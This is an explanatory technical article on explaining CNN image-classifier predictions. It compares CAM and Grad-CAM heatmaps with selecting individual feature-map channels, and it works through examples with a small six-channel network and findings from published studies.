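# Explaining a CNN's prediction by selecting feature maps instead of merging them into one heatmap

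## Feature maps, class scores and how a heatmap merges them

A convolutional neural network (CNN) processes an image by sliding small grids of learned weights across it. A CNN that classifies images outputs a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. The scores don't show why the network favored that class, so researchers have built methods that explain individual predictions after they are made. The best-known kind of explanation is the heatmap, an overlay on the image whose bright areas mark the parts that raised a class's score.

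A program that draws a heatmap usually adds together several hundred intermediate grids, called feature maps. The alternative is to keep the same grids separate and identify the few that the prediction depends on.

### From a filter to a feature map

A filter is a small block of weights, and training sets their values. At each position of its input, the network multiplies the filter's weights by the values underneath, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero. Lin, Chen and Yan (2013), in *Network In Network*, give a formula for this step, which in the letters used below reads

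$$A^k_{ij} = \max(v_k \cdot x_{ij},\, 0)$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the patch of input around position $(i,j)$, and $v_k$ holds the weights of filter $k$. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero. The results for all positions form a grid called the feature map, or channel, of filter $k$, and the numbers in the grid are its activations. Since the filter applies the same weights at every position, shifting a pattern within the picture also shifts its activations in the map.

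A filter also covers every channel of its input. A 3×3 filter on a colour photograph has 27 weights, nine each for red, green and blue (Birchfield, 2026, *Introduction to Computer Vision*). *Multiple Input and Multiple Output Channels*, in Dive into Deep Learning, gives a small example. The input has two channels, each a 3×3 grid, one holding the numbers 0 to 8 and the other 1 to 9. The filter has a 2×2 slice for each channel, with weights 0, 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 3, 4. In the top left corner, the first slice gives 0×0 + 1×1 + 3×2 + 4×3 = 19 and the second gives 1×1 + 2×2 + 4×3 + 5×4 = 37, so the first activation is their sum, 56. The other three positions give 72, 104 and 120, completing a single 2×2 map from the two grids. A second filter, with every weight higher by one, produces a second map from the same input, with values 76, 100, 148 and 172.

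A layer therefore has as many channels as it has filters, and in image classifiers that number grows with depth. In the VGG networks from *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014), the first layers have 64 channels, and the count doubles in steps until it reaches 512. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced residual networks (ResNets). Its 18-layer and 34-layer versions also end in 512 channels, each a 7×7 grid, so the last layer holds 512 × 49 = 25,088 activations for one photograph. The deeper ResNets end in 2,048 channels in their standard versions, according to *Soft-CAM* (2025). A 3×3 filter that takes 512 channels as input has 4,608 weights. After training these weights are fixed, and only the activations change from image to image.

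In a residual network (ResNet), each block adds its input to the output of its filters, channel by channel, before the final ReLU. A map in the last layer is therefore the output of one filter plus the shortcut's values for the same channel. Explanation methods generally treat this sum as one channel.

Dive into Deep Learning cautions that training makes channels useful jointly, so even a simple pattern such as an edge may correspond to a combination of several channels rather than to a single one. Reading each channel as a detector for one kind of thing, such as a wheel or a patch of fur, is often useful, but nothing in the network's construction guarantees that this reading is accurate.

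### From feature maps to class scores

Many CNNs finish with two simple steps. Global average pooling replaces each feature map with its average, the pooled activation

$$F_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}$$

where $Z$ is the number of positions in the map. A linear layer then multiplies each pooled activation by a learned weight for the class in question and adds up the results:

$$S_c = \sum_k w^c_k F_k$$

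The class score, or logit, of class $c$ is $S_c$. Most networks also add a constant for each class, called the bias, which is not used below.

Lin and colleagues proposed global average pooling without a linear layer after it. Their last layer produced one feature map per class, and the average of that map was the class's score. There is little to select in the last layer of such a network, since each map belongs to one class by design. A ResNet has a linear layer after the pooling. With 512 final channels and 1,000 classes, that layer has 512,000 weights, and every channel can count for or against every class, so the design no longer determines which channels a prediction rests on.

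The last operation, softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. The probability of class $c$ is $e^{S_c}$ divided by the sum of $e^{S_k}$ over all classes $k$. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score does not change the probabilities. The margin $m$ is the predicted class's score minus a rival class's score. With two classes, the predicted class has probability $1/(1+e^{-m})$.

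### A network with six channels

A case small enough to compute by hand makes the later methods easier to compare. Take a layer with six channels, each a 2×2 map, followed by average pooling and a linear layer without bias. There are two classes, A and B. For one particular image the numbers are these:

| Channel | Pooled activation | Weight for A | Product for A | Weight for B | Product for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
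| 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | −1 | −2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class score | | | 6.5 | | 6 |

The network predicts A with a margin of 0.5, and softmax gives A a probability of $1/(1+e^{-0.5})$, about 0.622. It is a close call.

Each map has four cells, so its activations add up to four times its pooled value. Channels 1 and 2 have all their activation in the same cell, 16 in channel 1 and 12 in channel 2. Channels 3, 4 and 5 have totals of 8, 8 and 4. The positions of these activations don't affect either score, because pooling averages over position. Channel 6 has the largest weight in the table, 2 for class A, but adds nothing to either score because its map is zero everywhere on this image. The weights are the same for all images, so they aren't enough on their own to determine what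 mattered for this one.

### Class activation mapping and Grad-CAM

Class activation mapping (CAM), which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced, gets a heatmap out of these two steps by reversing the order of the sums. Put the definition of the pooled activation into the class score, and the sum over channels can move inside the sum over positions:

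$$S_c = \sum_k w^c_k \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}$$

The inner sum gives one number for each position, and those numbers are the heatmap:

$$M_c(i,j) = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}$$

The program then enlarges this coarse grid to the size of the photograph. Zhou and colleagues define pooling as a plain sum without the factor $1/Z$, which changes only the scale. With averaging, the class score is the mean of the heatmap's cells. In the six-channel network, the four cells of the map for A add up to 16 + 12 + 4 − 8 + 2 = 26, so the class score is 26/4 = 6.5.

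CAM works only on networks that end in pooling and one linear layer. The VGG networks end in three fully connected layers, in which each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. To apply CAM to VGG, Zhou and colleagues replaced those layers with a new convolutional layer, pooling and a softmax layer, then continued the training. The share of validation images that the network misclassified rose modestly, from 31.2% to 33.4%. However, the resulting heatmaps explain the rebuilt network rather than the original.

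Grad-CAM removes this restriction. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, replaced the weights of the linear layer with gradients. The gradient of a class score with respect to an activation is the rate at which the score changes when that activation changes slightly, and software can compute it for any differentiable network. Grad-CAM averages these gradients over all positions of a map to get a single channel weight:

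$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

It then multiplies each map by its channel weight, adds the maps together and applies a ReLU:

$$L_c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big)$$

All of this takes one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass.

Grad-CAM and CAM are nearly the same for a network that ends in average pooling and a linear layer. The gradient at every position is $w^c_k/Z$, so $\alpha^c_k$ is the CAM weight divided by $Z$, and rescaling the heatmap for display removes this constant. In the six-channel network, the Grad-CAM weights for class A are 0.25, 0.25, 0.125, −0.25, 0.125 and 0.5. The methods no longer match when more layers follow the maps. Selvaraju and colleagues call the channel weight a partial linearization of the rest of the network, meaning that it treats a curved function as a straight line near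 the current input. A channel can have a large gradient even if removing it completely would change little, and the reverse also happens.

### What the sum and the ReLU discard

Both formulas sum entries from the same table of products $w^c_k A^k_{ij}$, which has a row for each channel and a column for each position. For the 18-layer ResNet, the table has 512 rows and 49 columns. Summing each row gives 512 channel totals with no record of position. CAM instead sums each column (the $\sum_k$ in its formula), which gives 49 position totals and loses the channel information before the heatmap is drawn. Either set of totals adds up to the same number, which gives the class score when divided by $Z$.

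In the six-channel network, channels 1 and 2 add a total of 28 to the cell they share in the heatmap for A. Contributions of 16 and 12 give 28, but so do 14 and 14, or 28 and 0. Nobody can recover the split from the heatmap, however sharply it is drawn.

The ReLU in Grad-CAM also discards information. It is applied after the sum, so it removes negative cells rather than negative channels. Channel 4, for example, lowers the score of A by 2. If all 8 units of its activation lay in a cell where no other channel was active, the weighted sum there would be negative, the ReLU would set it to zero, and the heatmap would look as if no channel were active there. If they lay in the cell that channels 1 and 2 share, that cell would drop from 28 to 20 on the CAM scale. It would still be bright, and the heatmap would not show that channel 4 had lowered it.

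Selvaraju and colleagues used the ReLU because they wanted the map to show what supports the class, and they expected negative regions to belong to other objects in the picture. They tested this choice on the ImageNet localization task, where a method has to name the right class and draw a box around the object. The error was 59.65% with the ReLU and 74.98% without it. This result strongly supports using the ReLU to find objects, but it is weaker support for the heatmap as an account of the prediction, because evidence against a class also affects its score.

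Heatmaps can still be very useful when the answer to a question is a location. Birchfield trained a small network to tell cats from automobiles after adding a white square to the top left corner of every automobile image in the training set. On test images with the square, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM heatmap always fell inside it, but never did for a network that had not been trained on the squares. A person looking at those heatmaps would have caught the shortcut. On test images without the square, the brightest point still fell in that corner 92% of the time. In those cases the heatmap highlights ordinary background, and a reader who does not know about the square has to guess what the network's filters were matching.

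*CAM* has become the name of a family of methods. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers on these methods and finds a common form, a weighted sum of feature maps that usually passes through a ReLU or a similar function. Most of the papers differ in how they compute the weights, which layer they take the maps from and how they evaluate the result. Better weights can improve the heatmap, but it is still a sum over channels. Eshghi and colleagues say that a heatmap is not a complete explanation of a network. *CE-FAM* (2025), which proposes explanations in terms of concepts, makes the more specific criticism that these maps highlight regions but leave the user to work out what the pixels there mean.

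### The selection task

Selecting feature maps means stopping before the sum over channels. The task has three inputs: one image, one class $c$ and one layer of the network with $K$ channels. The output is a set of channels,

$$S \subseteq \{1, \dots, K\}$$

which is supposed to be faithful, that is, to name what the network used for this prediction. The set belongs to the image as much as to the class. A second photograph of the same kind of object can produce different activations in the same layer, and so a different set. Nor does the output have to include a picture, although a program can display each selected map separately.

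For the six-channel network, the answer is one of 64 subsets, including the empty set and the full set. {1, 2} is a natural candidate because those two channels add the most to the score of A, but that is only one possible standard, and the task as stated doesn't define how to compare subsets.

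## When a subset of feature maps explains more than one heatmap

A heatmap shows where the evidence for a class lies, but not which channels supplied it. This often matters little, but when several channels are active in the same place, the predicted class can depend on which channels they are.

### The same heatmap with a different prediction

In the six-channel network, channels 1 and 2 put 16 and 12 units of activation into the same cell. Suppose a second image produces 28 units in channel 1 and none in channel 2, while the other four maps stay the same. The pooled activations of the two channels go from (4, 3) to (7, 0).

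Both channels have weight 1 for class A, so the shared cell in the heatmap for A keeps its value, and no other cell changes either. The score of A is a quarter of the heatmap's total, so it stays at 6.5. For class B, however, channel 1 has weight 1 and channel 2 has weight 0:

$$S_B = 1 \times 7 + 0 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 2 = 9$$

The score of B rises from 6 to 9. The margin of A over B falls from 0.5 to −2.5, and the probability of A drops from 0.622 to about 0.076. The network now predicts B, but the CAM and Grad-CAM heatmaps for A do not change in any cell.

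In real networks, many more combinations of activations can produce the same heatmap. The heatmap's value at each position is a single weighted sum of the channels, so with 512 channels, the activations there can change in 511 independent ways without changing the heatmap, as long as none becomes negative.

An obvious reply is to draw a heatmap for B as well. In that heatmap, channel 1's contribution to the shared cell rises from 16 to 28. But software usually rescales each heatmap to its own maximum, so a reader would see the same cell at full brightness both times. A better reply comes from Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, who subtract the rival's score before drawing anything. Their channel weight is

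$$\alpha^{c,d}_k = \alpha^c_k - \gamma\,\alpha^d_k$$

where $d$ is a similar class and $\gamma$ sets how much of it to subtract (0.6 by default). They trace the problem to the final linear layer, where similar classes have similar weights. Two blue birds, the Blue Grosbeak and the Grandala, get nearly identical Grad-CAM heatmaps on the same photograph because the blue body raises both scores. Subtracting one score from the other moves the emphasis to the wings, where the species differ. In the six-channel network with $\gamma = 1$, channel 1 cancels out, and what channels 1 and 2 add to the shared cell falls from 12 to 0 (on the CAM scale). The flip is now visible.

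But the difference heatmap is still a sum over channels. Suppose we replace the 12 units of channel 2 in the first image with 24 extra units of channel 5 in the same cell. Channel 5 has weight 0.5 for A and 0 for B, so the 24 units add exactly what the 12 did. Both class scores stay the same, as do both heatmaps and their difference. If channel 2 responds to fur and channel 5 to grass, these are very different reasons for predicting A, and only a method that keeps the channels separate can distinguish them.

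### Predicting the network from its heatmaps

The arithmetic proves that the loss is possible. One way to test how much it hinders people in practice is to have them predict a network's output after studying its heatmaps, also called saliency maps.

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) ran such a study online with 64 people who had a technical background. The network was a VGG16 that could assign several object labels to one photograph. For each of 14 test images, participants saw 12 similar examples with the network's results: six correct detections, three misses and three false alarms. They then predicted whether the network would assign the label "cat" (for seven images) or "horse" (for the other seven). Half of the participants also saw heatmaps for the examples, but never for the test image. Independently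 of this, half saw the network's class scores.

The heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a class score backward through the network, dividing it among the units that produced it, down to the pixels. LRP also combines all the channels by the time it reaches the image, though it doesn't use the CAM formula.

Participants with heatmaps were right 60.7% of the time, against 55.1% without (p = 0.045). Class scores made no significant difference to accuracy, and neither heatmaps nor scores made people more confident. Both accuracy figures are below the 71% that a person would have scored by always answering yes, since the network reported the animal in ten of the 14 images (six correctly and four wrongly). Across all groups, accuracy was 79.4% when the network had correctly found the animal, 46.9% on false alarms and 36.7% on misses. (The paper's conclusion gives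 49.2% and 43.8% for the two kinds of error, apparently for the participants who saw heatmaps.)

The heatmaps did change what people noticed. Of the features that participants with heatmaps listed as important to the network, 83.9% were things a heatmap can highlight, such as legs or ears, compared with 54.6% in the groups without heatmaps. Participants with heatmaps mentioned colour, contrast and background less often. Alqaraawi and colleagues suspect that heatmaps may draw attention away from such general properties even when the network depends on them. The study covers only two classes, one network and one heatmap method, so the size of the effect may differ in other settings.

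Later results are more mixed. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps, 47 of which included a condition without explanations. Of these 47, 55.3% found a benefit for at least one condition or measure, 70.2% found no effect and 29.8% found harm. The percentages overlap because one study can report all three. Benefits were most consistent for detecting biased or faulty networks.

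Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) offer an explanation for this pattern in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They tested 1,150 people on three tasks, again asking them to predict a network's output on new images. One network told huskies from wolves by the background. After three rounds of training with Grad-CAM heatmaps, participants predicted its answers correctly 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for those who had seen no explanations. In another task, a ResNet often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and none of the six heatmap methods helped participants predict its answers. Knowing that a network used the snow is enough to predict whether it will answer husky or wolf, but knowing that it used a fox's ears doesn't help in the same way, because both foxes have ears and the heatmap doesn't show which property of the ears mattered. Consistent with this, the methods helped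 less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike, though three datasets are weak evidence for a general rule.

### Heatmaps that hardly depend on the class

Some heatmaps look much the same whichever class they are supposed to explain. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab (2020), in *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods*, traced one cause to how methods treat negative gradients. Several successors of Grad-CAM discard negative gradients or take absolute values before adding up the channels. In the six-channel network, taking absolute values would make channel 4 add 2 to the evidence for A instead of subtracting 2.

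They drew heatmaps for the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring class of each image, using a VGG-16, and measured the correlation between the two. For Grad-CAM, the correlation was 0.03. When they added an absolute value to Grad-CAM, the correlation rose to 0.69 in the last layer and to between 0.94 and 0.99 in earlier blocks. Grad-CAM++ and FullGrad, two published methods with positive aggregation, had correlations of 0.37 and 0.48.

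A second test used photographs with several kinds of object. A heatmap scored a hit if its brightest point fell on the object it was meant to explain. Grad-CAM's hit rate fell from 74.1% to 48.9% when the researchers used the top class's heatmap for every object in the image. With the absolute value, the rate fell only from 60.4% to 58.1%, so the heatmaps for different classes mostly highlighted the same thing. These heatmaps outline whatever stands out in the picture, and they can look convincing even though they explain very little about the prediction.

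Ordinary Grad-CAM does well here, but telling the most likely class from the least likely is an easy test. In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) compared the top two classes instead. They sampled 1,000 validation images for each network, kept those it classified correctly and measured how much the brightest 5% of pixels overlapped between the two heatmaps. A method passed under a lenient standard, a median overlap significantly below 50%. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM passed with a DenseNet-201 (p < 0.0001) but failed with a ConvNeXt (p = 0.87), a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19 (both p = 1). Because the test was one-sided, a p-value near 1 means that the overlaps tended to lie above 50%, which is stronger evidence than a failed significance test normally gives.

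CASE, the method they propose, removes the part of the gradient shared with the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target. It passed on all four networks. On the ResNet, however, hiding the brightest pixels in CASE's heatmap lowered the network's confidence by 0.141 on average, which is not significantly different from 0.136 for Grad-CAM.

To find out why DenseNet was the exception, Williamson and colleagues counted active channels, defined as those with a pooled activation above 0.001. In DenseNet's last convolution, fewer than 20 were active on average for a typical class, compared with several hundred in the other networks. At a later DenseNet layer, where the typical count was around 1,050, Grad-CAM failed the test again. They conclude that a sparse layer whose active channels vary with the class gives more distinct heatmaps. The low count partly reflects the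 layer's size, because the last convolution in a standard DenseNet-201 outputs only 32 channels, which the network then joins to nearly 1,900 others before classifying. Still, the result suggests that which channels are active carries information about the class, and that a heatmap can blur this information when hundreds of channels overlap.

A merged heatmap can even highlight the wrong location. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, trained a VGG-style network with some of its connections fixed at zero, so that nothing in the bottom 24% of the image could affect the output. They tested it on composite images with one animal in the visible part and another of the same class in the blind strip. On average, the norm of the Grad-CAM heatmap within the strip was 22.7% of the norm of the whole heatmap. Grad-CAM gives each channel a single weight,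 so a channel that is useful at the top of the image also contributes to the heatmap at the bottom. This result supports using better weights more than it supports selection. HiResCAM, which weights every position separately, put nothing in the strip although it also merges the channels, whereas displaying a selected channel's raw activations would still highlight the strip.

### Dogs in a frisbee detector

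The best example of separate channels revealing something useful comes from object detection, where a network draws boxes around objects and labels them, and segmentation, where it labels every pixel. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022) point out in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* that heatmaps for these networks often just resemble the predicted box or outline, which the user already has. They used LRP to compute each channel's relevance and to make heatmaps for individual channels, which let them measure how much of a channel's relevance lay outside the object.

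In YOLOv6, a widely used detector, some of the channels relevant to frisbees respond to dogs. When researchers painted the dog out of a photograph, the network no longer detected the frisbee. When they instead switched off the dog channels, the frisbee score fell by about 6% in images with a dog but did not change significantly in images without one.

The second test is more informative, even though the effect is small, because painting out a dog changes many things in a picture at once, while switching off a few channels tests a specific claim about what the network used. The 6% also suggests that these channels carried only part of the dog's influence. The result was stronger for surfboards. In some images, switching off three background channels was enough to lose the detection. Channels for people affected surfboard detections more than surfboard channels affected detections of people.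 This fits the training data, in which 97% of images with a surfboard also showed a person, but only 5% of images with a person showed a surfboard.

### The case for keeping the heatmap

"Channel 106" explains nothing to a reader until someone has worked out what the channel responds to, and the answer may depend on the class. Dreyer and colleagues found that YOLOv6 used one wave-like texture for the water around boats, the feathers of birds and the blankets on beds. A heatmap also needs interpretation, but the reader can see which part of the photograph it refers to.

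Single channels may not be the right unit. In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) also object that heatmaps show where the evidence is but not what it is, so they explain predictions through named attributes such as "yellow beak". They represent each attribute as a direction across all the channels of a layer and map where it appears in the image.

A more serious problem for selection is that the evidence may be spread across too many channels for a short list. In the four networks that Dreyer and colleagues studied, covering 80% of the relevance took between 18% and 53% of a layer's channels, depending on the network and the version of LRP. In a layer of 512 channels, that would be roughly 90 to 270, too many to inspect for one prediction. A much smaller set might still be enough to keep or flip the prediction, since that is a different requirement from covering most of the relevance,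 but this has to be checked for each network.

A heatmap also takes less work. Grad-CAM is quick to compute, and the user can read the result straight away. Selection requires choosing the channels and then finding out what they respond to. There is also little direct evidence that channel subsets help people more. Müller found that plain saliency maps did worse in 76% of the 25 studies that compared them with extended versions or other kinds of explanation, but those studies cover many techniques and do not isolate feature-map selection.

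### Which output for which question

A heatmap is the natural choice for showing where the evidence lies, preferably one that weights each position separately. This covers many practical checks, such as whether a network relied on a caption, a watermark or the snow behind a wolf. When two classes compete and the parts that distinguish them are in different places, as with the wings of the two blue birds, a heatmap of the score difference should be enough.

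Selecting channels is worth the extra work when the location of the evidence is already known or does not explain the prediction. For example, two fox species may differ only in the shape of their ears, and a frisbee detector may use features of a dog that overlaps the frisbee. Selecting channels is also better for testing whether a prediction would hold without a particular learned feature, because you can switch off a channel without changing the photograph.

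## Choosing the layer, the unit, the target and the way to switch a channel off

Selecting channels requires choosing a layer to take them from, a rule for what counts as one candidate, a number to explain and a value to write into the channels that are switched off. Different choices can produce different subsets for the same image, even with the same selection method.

### Which layer

Most heatmap methods explain a single layer, almost always the last convolutional one, according to the review in *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026). The last layer is also the easiest for selecting channels. If only average pooling and a linear layer follow it, setting a channel to zero lowers the class score by exactly the channel's weight times its pooled activation, regardless of the other channels. In the six-channel network, switching off channels 1 and 2 together lowers A's score by 7, the sum of their separate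 contributions of 4 and 3.

In earlier layers, the effects of switching off individual channels no longer add up, because more filters and ReLUs follow. Suppose a filter in the next layer adds two channels, subtracts 3 and applies a ReLU, and both channels have an activation of 3. The output is 3, and switching off either channel or both reduces it to zero. The individual effects sum to 6, but the joint effect is only 3. The joint effect can also be larger than the sum. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, disabled whole blocks of an image classifier that combines convolutions with other kinds of layer, including attention. Disabling all six attention blocks lowered accuracy by 20.6 percentage points, about seven times the sum of the six individual drops.

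Earlier layers have finer grids, so they locate a feature more precisely. But their features are simpler, such as edges and curves, and influence the prediction only through later layers. In an example from *FaCT* (2025), which traces a network's output back to concepts, a curve feature in an early layer supplies 2.9% of the activation of a wheel feature in a late layer. A reader given a list of curves would have to work out which ones formed the wheel.

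The end of the network is a reasonable default for selecting feature maps. Elisha and colleagues tried three late layers of a CNN for their concept-based explanations, and the last one did best on all four measures, though only slightly (one score rose from 50.39 to 51.10). However, the last convolution is not always the last layer before pooling. Williamson and colleagues got distinct heatmaps for competing classes from the last convolution in DenseNet-201, but it outputs only 32 of the 1,920 channels that reach the classifier, so a subset chosen there would leave out most of the channels the prediction could depend on.

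### Whole channels, single positions or directions

A whole channel is the simplest unit to select, since the network already computes it. A finer unit is one channel at one position, which gives 49 times as many candidates in the last layer of an 18-layer ResNet. It helps when a channel responds to two objects in the photograph and only one of them matters. But a feature often covers several neighbouring positions, so a single position then carries only part of its effect.

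Neither unit solves the problem of polysemantic channels, which respond to several unrelated things. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025), Hesse, Fischer and colleagues found that channel 1660 in the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50 responds strongly to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. They give two possible causes. A network may represent a feature as a combination of channels, or it may pack more features into a layer than the layer has channels. Packing works best for things that rarely appear together, such as a beak and a car mirror.

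A channel can be relevant to two classes without being polysemantic. For example, two dog breeds can share a fur channel. Hesse and colleagues therefore averaged, for each class, how much every channel in the previous layer contributed to the channel in question, then compared the two lists. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists with the same proportions, was 0.47 for clocks and cauliflowers, below their cut-off of 0.5.

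They then split such channels in two without changing the network's output. Each new channel keeps the incoming connections for one class and loses those that are mainly for the other. A third channel subtracts what the two still share. On average, images of the first class activated the first new channel at 114% of the original level and the second at −9%. Images of the second class activated them at −21% and 125%, respectively. The method relies on class labels, so it would miss two unrelated patterns that occur within one class.

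When a channel responds to more than one pattern, the reader can often tell which one is present in a single photograph, as when channel 1660 is active on a picture of a clock with no vegetables in it. This is harder when the patterns are subtle, or when nobody has yet noticed that the channel responds to a second one.

An alternative is to select directions, meaning weighted mixtures of channels. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Decom-CAM*, obtain them by singular value decomposition (SVD). They multiply every activation by its gradient for the predicted class, which gives a table $T$ with a row for each channel and a column for each position. SVD rewrites this table as a sum of components:

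$$T = \sum_r \sigma_r\, u_r v_r^\top$$

Here $u_r$ is a mixture of channels, $v_r$ is a map over positions and $\sigma_r$ is the size of the component. Decom-CAM keeps the few largest components. In examples from several versions of the image model CLIP, the maps highlight a cat's ear and the red cross on a medical ship.

Decom-CAM finally merges these maps into a heatmap. For each map, it blurs the photograph everywhere except where the map is bright and measures how much the class's score recovers, compared with a fully blurred photograph. These gains determine the maps' weights. The brightest point of the merged heatmap fell on the right object 86.86% of the time, compared with 85.70% for Grad-CAM++ and 82.85% for Grad-CAM. The evidence for the individual components is weaker and consists of example pictures and the finding that a few components cover most of the variance in the table.

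SVD also groups channels by where they are active, which is a drawback for selection. Channels 1 and 2 in the six-channel network share a cell. If no other channel is active there, SVD combines their entries for class A, 4 and 3, into one component of size $\sqrt{4^2+3^2} = 5$. In an image where channel 1 supplies all 28 units of activation, the component has size 7. Decom-CAM rescales each map before displaying it, so both images give the same map for A, although the network predicts A for one and B for the other. The images differ in the mixture $u_r$, which the map does not show.

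A sparse autoencoder instead learns directions that recur across many images. It is a small network that rewrites the activations of all channels at one position, $x$, as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The directions $d_i$ and the constant $b$ are the same for every image, and training pushes most of the strengths $f_i(x)$ toward zero. There can be many more directions than channels. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied the technique to an older CNN, sampling ten positions from each training image.

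Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied a sparse autoencoder to a ConvNeXt-Tiny, a small CNN that sorted aircraft photographs into 70 families with 92.2% accuracy. The CNN's final stage has 768 channels on a 7×7 grid, so each photograph provides 49 vectors. The autoencoder expands each vector into 8,192 features, and its reconstructions account for 99.78% of the variance in the test activations. Several features correspond to recognizable parts such as landing gear, cockpits and the struts of biplanes. The 50 patches that activated feature 2545 most strongly all came from Boeing 737s and mostly showed the rear landing gear, though some showed the engine. None of the eight features that Sharma examined in detail responded to only one part.

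Sharma tested these eight features in two ways. Blurring the 3×3 neighbourhood around a feature's strongest position lowered the true class's score by 4.503 on average and changed the prediction in 22.0% of cases, compared with 1.074 and 4.5% for random regions. Setting the feature itself to zero lowered the score by only 0.007 at the strongest position and 0.098 over the whole grid, and changed no predictions. Blurring disturbs every feature in the region, so the gap suggests that the evidence is spread over many of them. Zeroing random features had almost no effect, but this is a weak control because most features in a sparse code are probably inactive on any given image.

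Splitting channels into cleaner features therefore does not guarantee a short list, but it may give a more faithful one. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that explanations built from sparse features beat those built from polysemantic neurons on every measure, though in transformers, which rely on attention instead of convolution. For a CNN, whole channels are the better starting point if the important ones are easy to interpret, because an autoencoder adds a second model with its own errors.

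### Score, probability or margin

In the six-channel network, channel 1 contributes 4 to the score of A, more than any other channel. It also contributes 4 to B, so it adds nothing to A's margin over B. Setting it to zero lowers A from 6.5 to 2.5 and B from 6 to 2, so the probability of A stays at 0.622. Channel 2 contributes only 3 to A but nothing to B, and without it the network predicts B. An explanation of what supports A should therefore include channel 1, but an explanation of why the network chose A over B should not.

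The aircraft classifier has similar cases. Feature 6392 responds to the windows of commercial airliners. Setting it to zero lowered the true class's score by 0.074 but its margin over the strongest rival class by only 0.016, presumably because the rival aircraft have windows too. Feature 3892 responds to the wings and engines of Boeing 747s. Setting it to zero lowered the score by 0.237 and the margin by 0.352, so the strongest rival's score must have risen.

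With more than two classes, using a margin requires choosing a rival class. Switching channels off can change which rival scores highest, and this makes the results harder to compare. Fixing the rival in advance avoids this problem, but a third class may then score higher than both.

Probability depends on the scores of all classes, but it hardly changes once the network is confident. In the six-channel network, lowering the margin by half a point reduces the probability of A from 0.622 to 0.5. Starting from a margin of 10, the same change reduces it only from 0.99995 to 0.99993. The average probability of the true class can even rise while accuracy falls, as happened when Kousar and Zia disabled one attention block. For a close call between two classes, the margin is usually the most informative target.

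### What to put in a channel's place

Switching off a channel means replacing its activations, most often with zeros, with the channel's average over a dataset or with its values on another image. If $r_k$ is the pooled value of the replacement, the class score computed from the last layer changes by

$$\Delta S_c = w^c_k\,(r_k - F_k)$$

Setting channel 1 to zero lowers A's score by 4 points. If the channel's average over the dataset is 4, the same as its value on this image, replacing it with the mean leaves the score unchanged. Using values from an image on which the channel reaches 7 would raise the score by 3 points. Channel 6 is inactive on this image, so setting it to zero changes nothing, but if its average is 1, replacing it with the mean raises A's score by 2 points.

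*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that replacing a component's activation with zero removes both its average and its deviation from that average, while replacing it with the mean removes only the deviation. With mean replacement, a channel therefore matters only if its activation on this image is unusual.

After a ReLU, zero means that the input didn't match the filter, but later layers may not treat it as neutral. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) raises this objection for language models. It may also apply to CNNs, because *What is Missing?* (2026) found that all 512 channels examined in a VGG-19, and 2,036 of 2,048 in a ResNet-50, encode the absence of something. If a channel is active when a pattern is missing, setting it to zero can have the same effect as adding the pattern to the image.

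Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this spoofing, as opposed to deletion, which only removes information. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that damages the network's predictions least on average. In the language model GPT-2 small, on a sentence-completion task, this constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero for the median component, 33.0% as much as the mean, and 17.7% as much as values from another input. Most of the damage from the usual replacements in this test came from the replacement value rather than from the missing component.

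### Activations that never occurred in training

Every common replacement can create combinations of activations that the later layers never received in training. Zeroing most of a layer can leave much less activity than any photograph produces. A channel that is strongly active on a few images and inactive on the rest has a low average, and mean replacement puts that value at every position in the grid, a pattern the filter may never produce. Values from another image are realistic for each channel separately, but they may conflict with the channels that remain.

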